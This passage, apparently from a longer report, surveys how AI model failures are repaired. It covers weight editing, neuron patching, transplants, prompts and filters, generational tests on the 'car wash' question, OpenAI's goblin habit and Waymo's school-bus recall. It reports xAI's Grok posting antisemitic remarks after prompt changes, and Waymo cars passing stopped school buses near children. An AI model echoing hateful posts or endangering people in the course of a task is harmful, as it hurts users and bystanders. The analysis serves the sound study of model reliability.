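The scoring that makes MEMIT look close to a perfect local repair here was generous. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions, then had them answer as they would for a user. The average success rate over six methods on a Llama 2 model was 38.5%, compared with about 96% reported in earlier work. Rates ranged from 1.2% for GRACE to 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning, with ROME at 58.5% and MEMIT at 55.2%.

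The usual tests of edited models supplied the correct beginning of the answer at every step, a practice called teacher forcing, so one wrong token could not lead to others. They also ignored anything beyond the length of the correct answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In an experiment on Llama 3, the success rate of the editing method ROME fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the output was no longer cut off at the correct answer's length. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) now treats answers that the model writes unaided as a core measure.

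The third test has its own problems. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that an unedited Llama 3 model scored 35.7% on about half of a common dataset for this test and zero on the other half. A low score on such a dataset after an edit is therefore weak evidence of damage, and researchers can't detect damage using questions the model already failed.

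### When one fact implies others

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France and infer that somebody in Seattle needs a passport to visit it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences ripple effects and introduces a test of them. The method that performed best states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. This fits the earlier finding that models can often reason from a fact in the prompt but not from the same fact in their weights.

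Two years later, *ChainEdit* (2025) still described logical consequences as the hardest category, because the model has to combine the edited fact with others it has already learned. Even the simplest consequence can need its own edit. MEMIT must change "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately, which is another example of the reversal curse.

One explanation, based on the gradient rule, is that an edit should spread to a related fact when both need the weights to move in similar directions. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compared the gradients of edited facts with those of related facts, and found that edits carried over better when the gradients were similar. But facts with similar gradients aren't always logically connected. An unrelated fact about a similar subject may have a gradient very like the edited fact's,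 even when a logical consequence of the edit doesn't.

### A thousand edits in a row

A developer would want to repair failures as they come in, so small side effects would add up. If each edit broke one right answer in 2,000, a test with 100 questions would usually miss the damage. If the edits broke answers independently of one another, about 39% of the originally right answers would be wrong after 1,000 edits (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰).

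Editing one fact in a model can damage its other answers. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time and found a continuous decline in its answers about neighbouring facts. In the realistic test by Yang and colleagues, the average success rate across editing methods was 9.3% after 1,000 successive edits, or about 3% with fine-tuning excluded. Fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but it preserved only 0.4% of Llama 3's unrelated answers. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate module, preserved all the unrelated answers but got only about 2% of the edited ones right. Later edits also overwrote earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches, the success rate on the first batch dropped sharply as they added the others.

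The three-weight model had this problem too, and fitting both questions together solved it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) reports the same contrast on a large scale. Editing in one batch remains effective after 10,000 facts, while the leading one-at-a-time methods are far less effective. The paper proposes a method that makes edits one at a time but always produces the same weights as a single batch would. This is possible for a lookup table because the best fit depends only on running sums of the keys and values, and a program can add each new edit to those sums.

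Other methods from 2026 limit the damage in different ways:

- *ManiEdit* (2026) kept a Qwen model's general abilities close to their original level through 500 edits. Two competing methods had reduced the scores to almost zero after 100.
- *EngramEdit* (2026) kept over 96% of a model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits, with a larger loss on recognising paraphrases. It edits a separate memory indexed by short word sequences, so it needs a model that has one.
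- RoSE, the method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), worked well over short runs. On a Llama model its overall score was 67.3% after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40.

This is real progress, but each method's inventors ran the comparison, and earlier methods have not always worked as promised. RECT, one of the two methods that collapsed in the *ManiEdit* experiment, was designed to protect general abilities. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) suggests that such protection fails because successive edits mainly disturb the directions in the weights that carry general abilities, so guarding the stored facts is not enough. Batch editing may also be less reliable than the November paper suggests. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch, but it still scored below 30% when the model had to answer normally.

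### Repairing a few neurons

Many failures, such as misclassified images, don't involve a fact about a named subject. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to repair image classifiers by changing a handful of weights. Their program, Arachne, searches only the weights that lead into the final output. It selects those that strongly influence the answer and for which a small change would sharply alter the loss on the faulty image, then tests many new values for them. It scores each attempt by how many faulty images it corrects and how many of 200 correctly classified images stay correct.

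One classifier's most common mistake was labelling cats as dogs. The repair method Arachne used five of these mislabelled pictures at a time, selecting an average of about five weights to change. It reduced the mistake by 27.5% on the training pictures and 21.3% on new ones, without additional data. But the repaired classifier labelled more dogs as cats, so part of the improvement came from moving the boundary between the two. The researchers had also stopped the classifier's training early to give it more faults, and these were probably easier to fix.

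One experiment compared the repair method Arachne with retraining on the same few pictures. For birds that the classifier had labelled as deer, retraining corrected 75% of the chosen pictures and Arachne 44%. But in 80% of its attempts, Arachne corrected at least one picture without causing an error on any of 200 pictures that the classifier already got right, compared with 20% for retraining. The retrained classifiers still had higher overall accuracy, so the better repair depends on whether the developer cares more about that or about keeping those 200 pictures correct.

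*Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models that write code. Its method, MINT, ranks neurons by their contribution to the wrong token. It then simulates a change to each of the top ten and patches the one whose change most favours the right token, because the neuron that caused a mistake may not be the best one for correcting it. MINT patched an average of one neuron per failure it solved.

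For example, a model kept calling a function named "manhattan", which doesn't exist in the library it was using. After the repair it used the correct name, "cityblock", including in a differently worded task, and still used the neighbouring function "chebyshev" correctly. On a set of 450 small coding examples, repairs raised accuracy on related cases by 27 to 68 percentage points, depending on the model, but also affected 5% to 16% of unrelated cases, which is a lot for a change to one neuron. In another case, MINT corrected every wrong token in a command, but the repaired model then wrote "path_to" where it had previously put a slash.

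Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain why such spillover is likely. Because of superposition, a neuron that responds to Hindi may also respond to a topic or a style. To make Hindi or Spanish a model's default language, they first separate the features mathematically and then adjust the separated features. They also warn that a few weights matter so much that damaging them can ruin the whole model. A repair that changes few weights can therefore still have very large effects.

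### Transplanting parts of an older model

If an update has destroyed a skill, the old model still has it. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, propose copying the relevant weights back. They give both models the same questions, find the blocks of weights whose outputs differ most, and replace those blocks in the updated model with the old model's. This takes no training, but the two models must have the same structure.

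The researchers tested this on Microsoft's Phi-3 and its successor, Phi-3.5, using 50 mathematics questions. When answers were limited to 128 tokens, Phi-3 got 30% right and Phi-3.5 got 16%. A transplant from Phi-3 raised Phi-3.5's score to 26%. With a limit of 512 tokens, Phi-3.5 was ahead without a transplant, and the best transplant was from Phi-3.5 into Phi-3. Phi-3.5's apparent loss of skill may therefore have been partly due to its longer solutions.

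The gain from 16% to 26% is five more right answers out of 50, and the researchers used those same 50 questions to pick the best of five transplant sizes. That transplant replaced 64 blocks, about half of the model's total. The researchers write that it largely preserves the model's other functions, but they measured only mathematics. A developer who wants to restore one skill would need to know what else had reverted to the old version.

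### Sixteen methods compared

Researchers had usually tested such repairs on different models and with different rules, and sometimes on the same data they used for the repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, December 2025) put 16 methods through the same tests on five image classifiers. Some retrain or fine-tune the whole model, some change particular layers, and others, such as Arachne, change selected neurons.

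| Type of repair | Existing errors corrected | Right answers broken (share of all images) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Selected neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% |
| Particular layers | 5.99% | 0.94% |

These averages nearly cancel out. In a classifier that is 86% accurate, correcting 14.82% of the errors fixes the answers for about 2.1% of all images, while the repair breaks 1.94%. The neuron methods corrected half as many errors as the whole-model methods but broke almost as many right answers, so changing fewer weights did surprisingly little to prevent new errors. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and classifier corrected more than 5% of errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those 11 adjusted the whole model.

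The study also measured fairness between groups and resistance to deliberately altered images. No method was best at repair and also preserved every other property. One method corrected 36.49% of errors but introduced errors on 12.39% of images, while another introduced none but corrected almost nothing. Results were also worse on bigger networks. Arachne corrected 12.7% of errors on handwritten digits but only 0.34% on ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 categories.

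The study didn't include language models, so its percentages don't transfer to chatbots, but a partial remedy it found might transfer. Letting the original and repaired classifiers vote on each answer reduced the side effects and kept accuracy fairly high, although it requires running two models.

### Instructions and filters

An instruction doesn't change the weights, so a developer can undo it completely. It works best when the model already has the ability and only needs a reminder or a fact. For this reason, stating a new fact in the prompt handled ripple effects better than weight editing did. An instruction can also quickly suppress an unwanted habit, as OpenAI did with its instruction against mentioning goblins. But an instruction can't supply a skill that the model lacks, and it applies to every request.

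xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed how far an instruction can reach. Its chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. After Musk complained that Grok was repeating the mainstream media, xAI changed its published system prompt in early July 2025, telling Grok to distrust media viewpoints and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and temporarily stopped Grok's text replies.

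In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a related but different set of instructions, which an update had activated for 16 hours. The instructions were not to worry about offending people, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI said it had found these lines by removing instructions and testing the results, much as Anthropic did with its word limit for Claude Code. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its other values and to echo hateful posts in the same conversation.

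None of those lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so a search of the prompt for hateful content would have found nothing. A test with polite questions would also have missed the problem, because the harm depended on what users had written. Still, xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying model, and xAI could remove the cause without retraining. That made it considerably easier to fix than a bad change to the weights.

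A filter affects only the answers it flags, so its effects are more confined than those of an instruction. It suits failures that another program can identify reliably, such as a leaked password or a sum that a calculator can check. When failures are rare, most of the answers that even a good filter blocks are harmless, because harmless answers far outnumber failures. A filter also protects only people who use the model through the developer's service. The downloaded version of DeepSeek R1, for example, ran without the service's filter.

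### Which repairs have stayed local

Developers can now often change a single fact about a named subject without noticeable damage elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found little harm from single edits, and ROME corrected 69% of the failed questions on Llama 3 even under their strict test. MINT's repair of a function name also succeeded, at least on the few related tasks its inventors tried. Arachne's repair of the cat pictures was only partly local, because it reduced accuracy on dogs but barely affected the other animals. Long series of edits failed badly until recently, and the 2026 methods still need independent tests in which the models answer normally. Even after one edit, it remains difficult to get a model to apply the logical consequences of the new fact.

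The main editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, don't fit the car wash mistake. They correct a wrong property stored for a subject, but the model already represents correctly what a car wash is. An engineer could treat "car wash" as the subject and "drive" as its new property. The model might then recommend driving even to someone who only wants to ask about prices, and the edit would teach it nothing about similar cases, such as taking a dog to the vet.

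A good test of whether local repair works in general would start with about 200 failures from real use, including many logic failures, chosen by people who had not designed the method. The developer would repair them one after another in the same model. After the last repair, the model should correctly answer new versions of all 200 in its own words, including questions that depend on a consequence of the repair. On 10,000 unrelated questions, it should have no more negative flips than the original model has when it answers them twice. The method should also succeed on a second model of a different design. A method that worked for facts but not for errands would still be useful for keeping a chatbot up to date on who runs which company.

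## Do logic failures survive from one model generation to the next?

If developers can't easily edit the car wash mistake out of a model, it matters a lot whether newer models lose it anyway. Optimists expect them to, while pessimists expect the mistake to come back in another form. A correct answer from a new model doesn't settle this. The model may no longer make the mistake, it may avoid it only when it reasons before answering, or it may avoid it only for the published wording and fail again when somebody asks about new tyres instead of a car wash.

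### The car wash question in February 2026

The question began as a post on the social network Mastodon on 15 February 2026. The person who posted it had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Hacker News discussion of the post drew 943 comments.

Wunderlich published results for 53 models four days later. Each model had to choose between "drive" and "walk" and give a reason. Eleven models chose correctly when asked once. When each model was asked ten times, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

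Four days is too short to train and release a model, so the question's fame doesn't explain why those five succeeded. That is good evidence for the optimists. But newer models weren't reliably better than older ones. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. If GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had been equally likely to answer correctly, all seven correct answers would have come from GPT-5 only about once in 650 such tests. However, Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, so the newer versions may have done worse only because they reasoned less before answering.

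Some correct answers came with reasons that had nothing to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In the ten later attempts, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time.

For comparison, the company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% said drive. GPT-5 did about as well, and only seven of the 53 models did better.

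### With and without reasoning

For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) ran 51 trials through chat products on 3 May 2026, turning reasoning on or off where the product allowed it. Horrocks worded the question slightly differently, mentioning only that the car was dirty and the car wash was 100 feet away before asking whether to walk or drive. The products answered incorrectly in 21 trials.

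With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, including the claim that driving 100 feet "would be more trouble than it's worth". Separately trained models would hardly ever produce identical sentences, so ChatGPT may have sent all four requests to the same model or reused a stored answer. If so, this is a single failure and doesn't show that the problem survived four versions. With reasoning on, all except GPT-5.4 correctly said to drive. GPT-5.2 also said to drive with reasoning off, when Horrocks used it through Microsoft's Copilot and added an instruction to rely only on its own reasoning.

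In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, company scientist Chris Hay says that the models that fail are mostly small or have reasoning switched off. The May trials only partly support this. Grok 4.3 answered incorrectly after two seconds in its automatic mode and correctly after 23 seconds in its most thorough mode. But Qwen3.6-Plus failed with reasoning on and off, while a smaller Qwen model passed both ways. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and changed its answer to walking. In May it still called the question a riddle but kept the right answer.

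Instructions on how to reason can work very well in a short prompt but poorly in a longer one. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with a short structured prompt. With the same structure inside a longer prompt from a commercial product, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another.

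### Errands that need the car and errands that don't

A model may answer "drive" because the errand requires the car, or because it recommends driving for most errands. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these reasons by asking each question in two versions, one with an unstated requirement and one with a small edit that removes it. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The researchers kept 100 pairs for which at least four of five people agreed on the better choice in each version, and asked ten models each question seven times in July 2026.

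They measure how well a model tells the versions apart by its selectivity,

S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often the model makes the choice that respects the requirement when it applies, and p_R is how often it makes that same choice when the requirement is gone. A model that always says "drive" would get every car wash question right, but its selectivity would be zero.

| | Requirement applies (p_A) | Requirement removed (p_R) | Selectivity | Car-wash-type errands right |
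|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | |

The last column covers 16 errands in which something has to be present at the destination. Opus 4.6 was right every time, on questions written after its release. GPT-5.4 was right less than half the time, and the gap is far too large to be chance, even with only 16 errands. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

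Opus 4.6 did less well on the same study's broader set of free-form questions, which had no such check by human raters. It answered 81% of the errand questions of this type correctly. GPT-5.2 got 63% and GPT-5.4 got 61%, so the failure rate barely changed between the two OpenAI versions.

Li and colleagues also looked at how seven openly available models reach their choice when they have to answer at once. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash and for a trip to buy coffee, and calculated

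s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. For the car wash, a model that applied the requirement would have a negative s at every distance. Instead, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve, shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, the model Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. The errand did make driving more likely, but the odds still favoured walking by about 134 to 1, and the model did not switch to driving until the distance reached 2 kilometres.

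GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. Its preference for walking was already weak, at only +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift towards driving was enough to reverse it. Yet in Wunderlich's test, which required a reason, the model answered "walk" nine times out of ten.

These curves are what pessimists would predict, since the models seem to add up associations instead of applying a rule. But the curves may not describe larger models that reason before answering. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective than the people who rated the questions, and a general tendency toward cautious answers seems unlikely to explain that across 100 different pairs.

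Testing on the pairs also showed that one apparent fix didn't work. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering had raised its score on the broader set of questions. On the pairs, the instruction hardly changed the model's answers when a requirement applied, and made it 5 points more likely to respect a requirement that wasn't there. Of 12 combinations of instruction and model that the researchers had planned in advance to test, only one clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04.

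### Knowing the requirement and ignoring it

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions that hide an impossible plan among distracting numbers. A user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, or fill up an electric car at a petrol station, and ask for a calculation that assumes the plan works. The researchers rewrote and selected their 1,145 questions so that a strong model would fail them. The scores are therefore low by design and are poor evidence of how models perform in ordinary use, but they can be used to compare model versions.

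Claude Opus avoided 44.5% of the traps in version 4.6 and 54.8% in version 4.7. OpenAI's model rose from 41.2% in GPT-5.4 to 45.5% in GPT-5.5. The smaller gain is less certain than a test of 1,145 questions would suggest, because the test includes up to five wordings of each scenario.

DeepSeek's newer model, V4 Pro, did worse than R1 here, although it had done better on the pairs. It avoided only 14.4% of the traps, compared with 23.8% for R1. V4 Pro completely missed the problem in 52% of its answers, compared with 60% for R1. But in 33% of its answers, about twice R1's share, it mentioned the problem and then went along with the plan anyway. Counting only how often a model spots the trap would therefore show progress, even though V4 Pro avoided fewer traps.

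When Wu and colleagues asked about a requirement without the distracting task, models that had failed could usually state it. This suggests that most of these failures aren't caused by a lack of knowledge. Short prompts also greatly reduced the failures, but every question in this benchmark contains a trap, so a prompt that made a model suspicious of everything would raise its score too.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) also includes variants of the car wash question, such as whether to walk or drive a rental car to the return lot. It put 100 brainteasers to eight models, ten times each. GPT-4o got 39.7% of the answers right, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning got 80.3%. Even the better models scored 6 to 16 points lower on consistency than on accuracy, so one correct answer from them doesn't mean the next will be correct.

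### Alice's sisters and puzzles made easy

Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, asked models this question with four pairs of small values for N and M. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair and almost never right with another, over 60 attempts each, so chance can't explain the difference.

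The models had no such trouble when the researchers asked how many girls were in the family. That question has the same answer and needs the same addition, so the difficulty wasn't with arithmetic or with reading the numbers. A model that had learned the rule should not do better with some small numbers than with others.

The reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI and DeepSeek R1 were right more often than models that answer directly, but their success still depended heavily on the numbers in the problem.

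Nezhurina and colleagues also found signs that the published wording had entered training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions of the problem written before the model existed than on later ones. To test whether training could cause this, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on similar problems, and its performance on the four number pairs rose from zero to strong. A developer who tested only those pairs would conclude that the failure was gone.

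In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed well-known puzzles to make them trivial, and called the results unpuzzles. For instance, the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river would become trivial if the boat had room for everything. Models that did very well on the originals tended to fail on the unpuzzles, in ways that suggested they had memorised solutions. This happened even when they could solve differently worded problems that needed the same logic.

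More training text could make these failures worse, because it would contain more copies of the original puzzles and their solutions. That would count against the optimists' expectation that larger collections of text will fill gaps. But both studies tested models released before 2026, so their results can't show whether the problem persists in current models.

### The models of autumn 2026

Nobody seems to have published car wash results with repeated trials for the models released in autumn 2026. The closest substitute is SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions with six options each, and every model answers each question five times.

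Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists scores as of 8 September of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.7% for people. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, had scored 41.7%. The human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so its standard error is at least 2.5 points, and the best models are about level with people.

OpenAI's models have the longest record across these tests. The SimpleBench scores for the three oldest come from the news site Aigazine.

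| Model | Car wash, February | Car wash with reasoning, May | Car-wash-type errands | Traps avoided | SimpleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 of 10 | | | | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 10 | | | | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 10 | right | 63.3% | | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | | wrong | 60.6% | 41.2% | |
| GPT-5.5 | | right | | 45.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | | | 83.6% |

The table shows no steady improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and scores on two separate tests fell from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. GPT-6 Astra then scored far higher. SimpleBench prompts models to think step by step and pick the most realistic answer, so its scores measure how models do when they reason and have some warning, which people don't give when they ask a chatbot about an errand.

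### Unclear questions, hasty people and single trials

Some critics of the car wash test say the question is unclear because the car might already be at the car wash. *The Car Wash Test*, an essay in the newsletter Thinking A.I.des, replies that a listener should assume ordinary circumstances unless told otherwise. Horrocks's wording is more ambiguous because it mentions a dirty car without stating that the user wants to wash it.

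The paired questions largely rule out this objection, because Li and colleagues dropped any scenario on which their raters disagreed, and models still failed. Missing information does matter, though, because the models mostly fail when they have to supply the requirement themselves. When the researchers added a clause that stated the requirement but not the answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 92% to 97% and Llama 4 Scout's from 80% to 97%.

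People also get these questions wrong. Of the 10,000 people who saw the car wash question, 28.5% chose walking, but they were tapping one of two buttons and had little reason to think about it. The paid raters in the paired study answered different questions and respected the requirement 96% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings decided which questions stayed in the study. Still, haste probably explains much of the difference. The wrong answers are weak evidence that more than a quarter of people don't know a car has to be present to be washed, and a model's wrong answer is equally weak evidence that it lacks the fact.

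The objection to single trials is harder to answer. *The Carwash Test*, Horrocks's page on method, defends them because people usually act on the first answer they get. Single trials are a fair way to describe what users encounter but a poor way to compare versions. Mistral's chatbot was right in two of three modes in March and in none of three in May, after a new model replaced the old one, and Horrocks concluded that the update had made it worse. If the two correct answers were distributed at random among the six trials, there would be a 20% chance of both falling in March. Ten trials are better, but even ten correct answers in a row are weak evidence that a failure is gone.

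Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, told IBM's writer that the car wash question no longer works because it is on Reddit and models have learned it. But many models had not learned it in May, when Horrocks's products still got it wrong in two-fifths of the trials.

### How the two views fare

Some logic failures seem to disappear in later models, while others disappear only in some settings or for some versions of a question. The car wash failure appears to be gone in Claude Opus 4.6, which passed every repeated test of the original question and all 16 related errands in the paired study, though it still made mistakes on the looser set. GPT-5.5 failed with reasoning off and passed with it on, but each setting was tested only once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the Alice's sisters question are the best example of a failure that disappeared for older versions of a question and returned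 in newer ones.

Logic failures often come back in a new form, and a model can state a requirement and still give advice that ignores it. The claim that language models can't learn to apply unstated requirements at all is harder to defend, because Opus 4.6 did so before the question was famous, and the most selective models now do almost as well as careful people. The reversal curse is known to result from training models left to right, but nobody has found a comparable reason why models should always fail at questions about errands.

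The optimists' case is strong over two years but weak over six months. Scores on everyday trick questions roughly doubled between o1-preview and the models of September 2026. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, however, waiting for the next version would not have fixed the car wash answer and might have made it worse. It is also hard to separate general improvement from training on famous failures, and the car wash question became an obvious candidate for such training after February.

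### A test that would decide

Researchers could settle much of this with about 1,000 pairs of questions that they never publish. As in Li and colleagues' work, each pair would have one version in which a requirement applies and one in which it doesn't. Half the pairs would be about errands where the person has to take something along. The other half would involve requirements that haven't been publicized, such as the oven being free or the person who has to sign being awake.

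Each time a developer released a model, the researchers would open 200 new pairs and test both the new model and its predecessor on them, ten times each, with reasoning on and off. They would need new pairs every time because a developer receives every question sent to its service and could train on it. Testing the predecessor on the same pairs would ensure that an easier batch didn't look like progress. A few hundred people should also answer the questions, with enough time to think.

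A model would solve a pair if it got both versions right at least nine times out of ten. Suppose a new model solves 15% of the pairs that its predecessor didn't, and loses 5% that its predecessor had solved. The gain is 10 points, with a standard error of

√((0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) / 200) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 points, so one release would be enough to detect it. An average gain of 5 points per release would take about four releases to establish.

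If the optimists are right, the share of solved pairs should rise in both halves over several releases. The pessimists would expect scores to rise mostly in the errands, which resemble the famous question, or to rise on one version of each pair while falling on the other. Scores might also rise only when reasoning is turned on. That would mean the model can apply the rule, but users would benefit only when the product gave it time to reason, and in May Grok's automatic mode allowed only two seconds.

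## What sets the time a repair takes?

Waiting for the next version makes sense only if it arrives sooner than a repair would. Developers rarely publish dates for the stages between a complaint and a release, so it is hard to say how long repairs usually take. Two failures are fairly well documented. OpenAI's chatbots mentioned goblins too often, and Waymo's driverless cars drove past school buses while children were getting on.

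### Goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was especially alarmed, because occasional use of the words did no harm.

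The goblins multiplied again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI ran a second analysis. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of these, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

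The prompt explained some of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers that mentioned the creatures higher. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. In terms of the gradient rule, a step that made goblins more likely with the Nerdy prompt also made them more likely without it.

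The habit could then pass from one round of training to the next, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as fine-tuning examples. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and the reward triples this rate. If the developer fine-tunes the next model on the resulting answers, that model starts by mentioning goblins in about three answers per 1,000, and the same reward raises this to nine. If the developer removes the reward before training the next model, the rate doesn't triple again, but the collected examples still teach the model to mention goblins in about three answers per 1,000.

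OpenAI therefore removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, and its search showed that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also overused. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so filtering out every creature word would have removed some good examples.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions. The habit is still in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want to restore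 the behaviour.

OpenAI seems to have found the link to Nerdy quickly once it looked, since GPT-5.4 came out in March and the personality was gone by the middle of the month. OpenAI doesn't say when it traced the habit to the reward. About four months passed between the two analyses, apparently with little work on the problem. OpenAI could probably have counted mentions of goblins by personality in November, but it had no strong reason to.

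After that, the training schedule caused the delay. The next version, GPT-5.6, was on ARC Prize's list on 9 July. If it was the first model to train without the reward, the correction took almost four months to reach the weights. OpenAI could presumably have restarted GPT-5.5's training, but few people would pay that much to remove references to goblins. Training data did not hold up the repair, which mostly meant deleting examples, and a program can do that.

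### School buses in Austin

The Waymo failure was more serious, and it began with a software update. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, gives Waymo's own chronology. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus and moved the car past the bus's flashing lights and extended stop arm.

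The features for priority vehicles were older than the release and had not caused this behaviour until the new predictions made them misfire. Sculley and colleagues warned about this kind of side effect. Waymo doesn't say which of these parts are learned models and which are ordinary code, so the case shows interference within a driving system but not necessarily within one set of weights.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. A media report about the incident led the regulator to open an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and describes earlier incidents of the same kind as very likely.

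Waymo's engineers were already seeing more of these events. They found the cause and wrote a fix in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release it without waiting for the next scheduled update. The first cars received it on 5 November and the last on 17 November.

The repair took 56 days from the first known case: 38 before the decision to release, six more until the first car received the update, and 12 for the rollout. Testing was therefore quick, although Waymo's reviews are elaborate. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, describes three layers of review: the leads of 12 kinds of safety assessment, a committee of senior staff, and a board that includes one of the company's chief executives. She says that no software update goes out without this review.

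On 24 November, Topka (2025), who ran the regulator's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and would file a recall for it. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, by which time all of them already had the new software.

### The violations that followed

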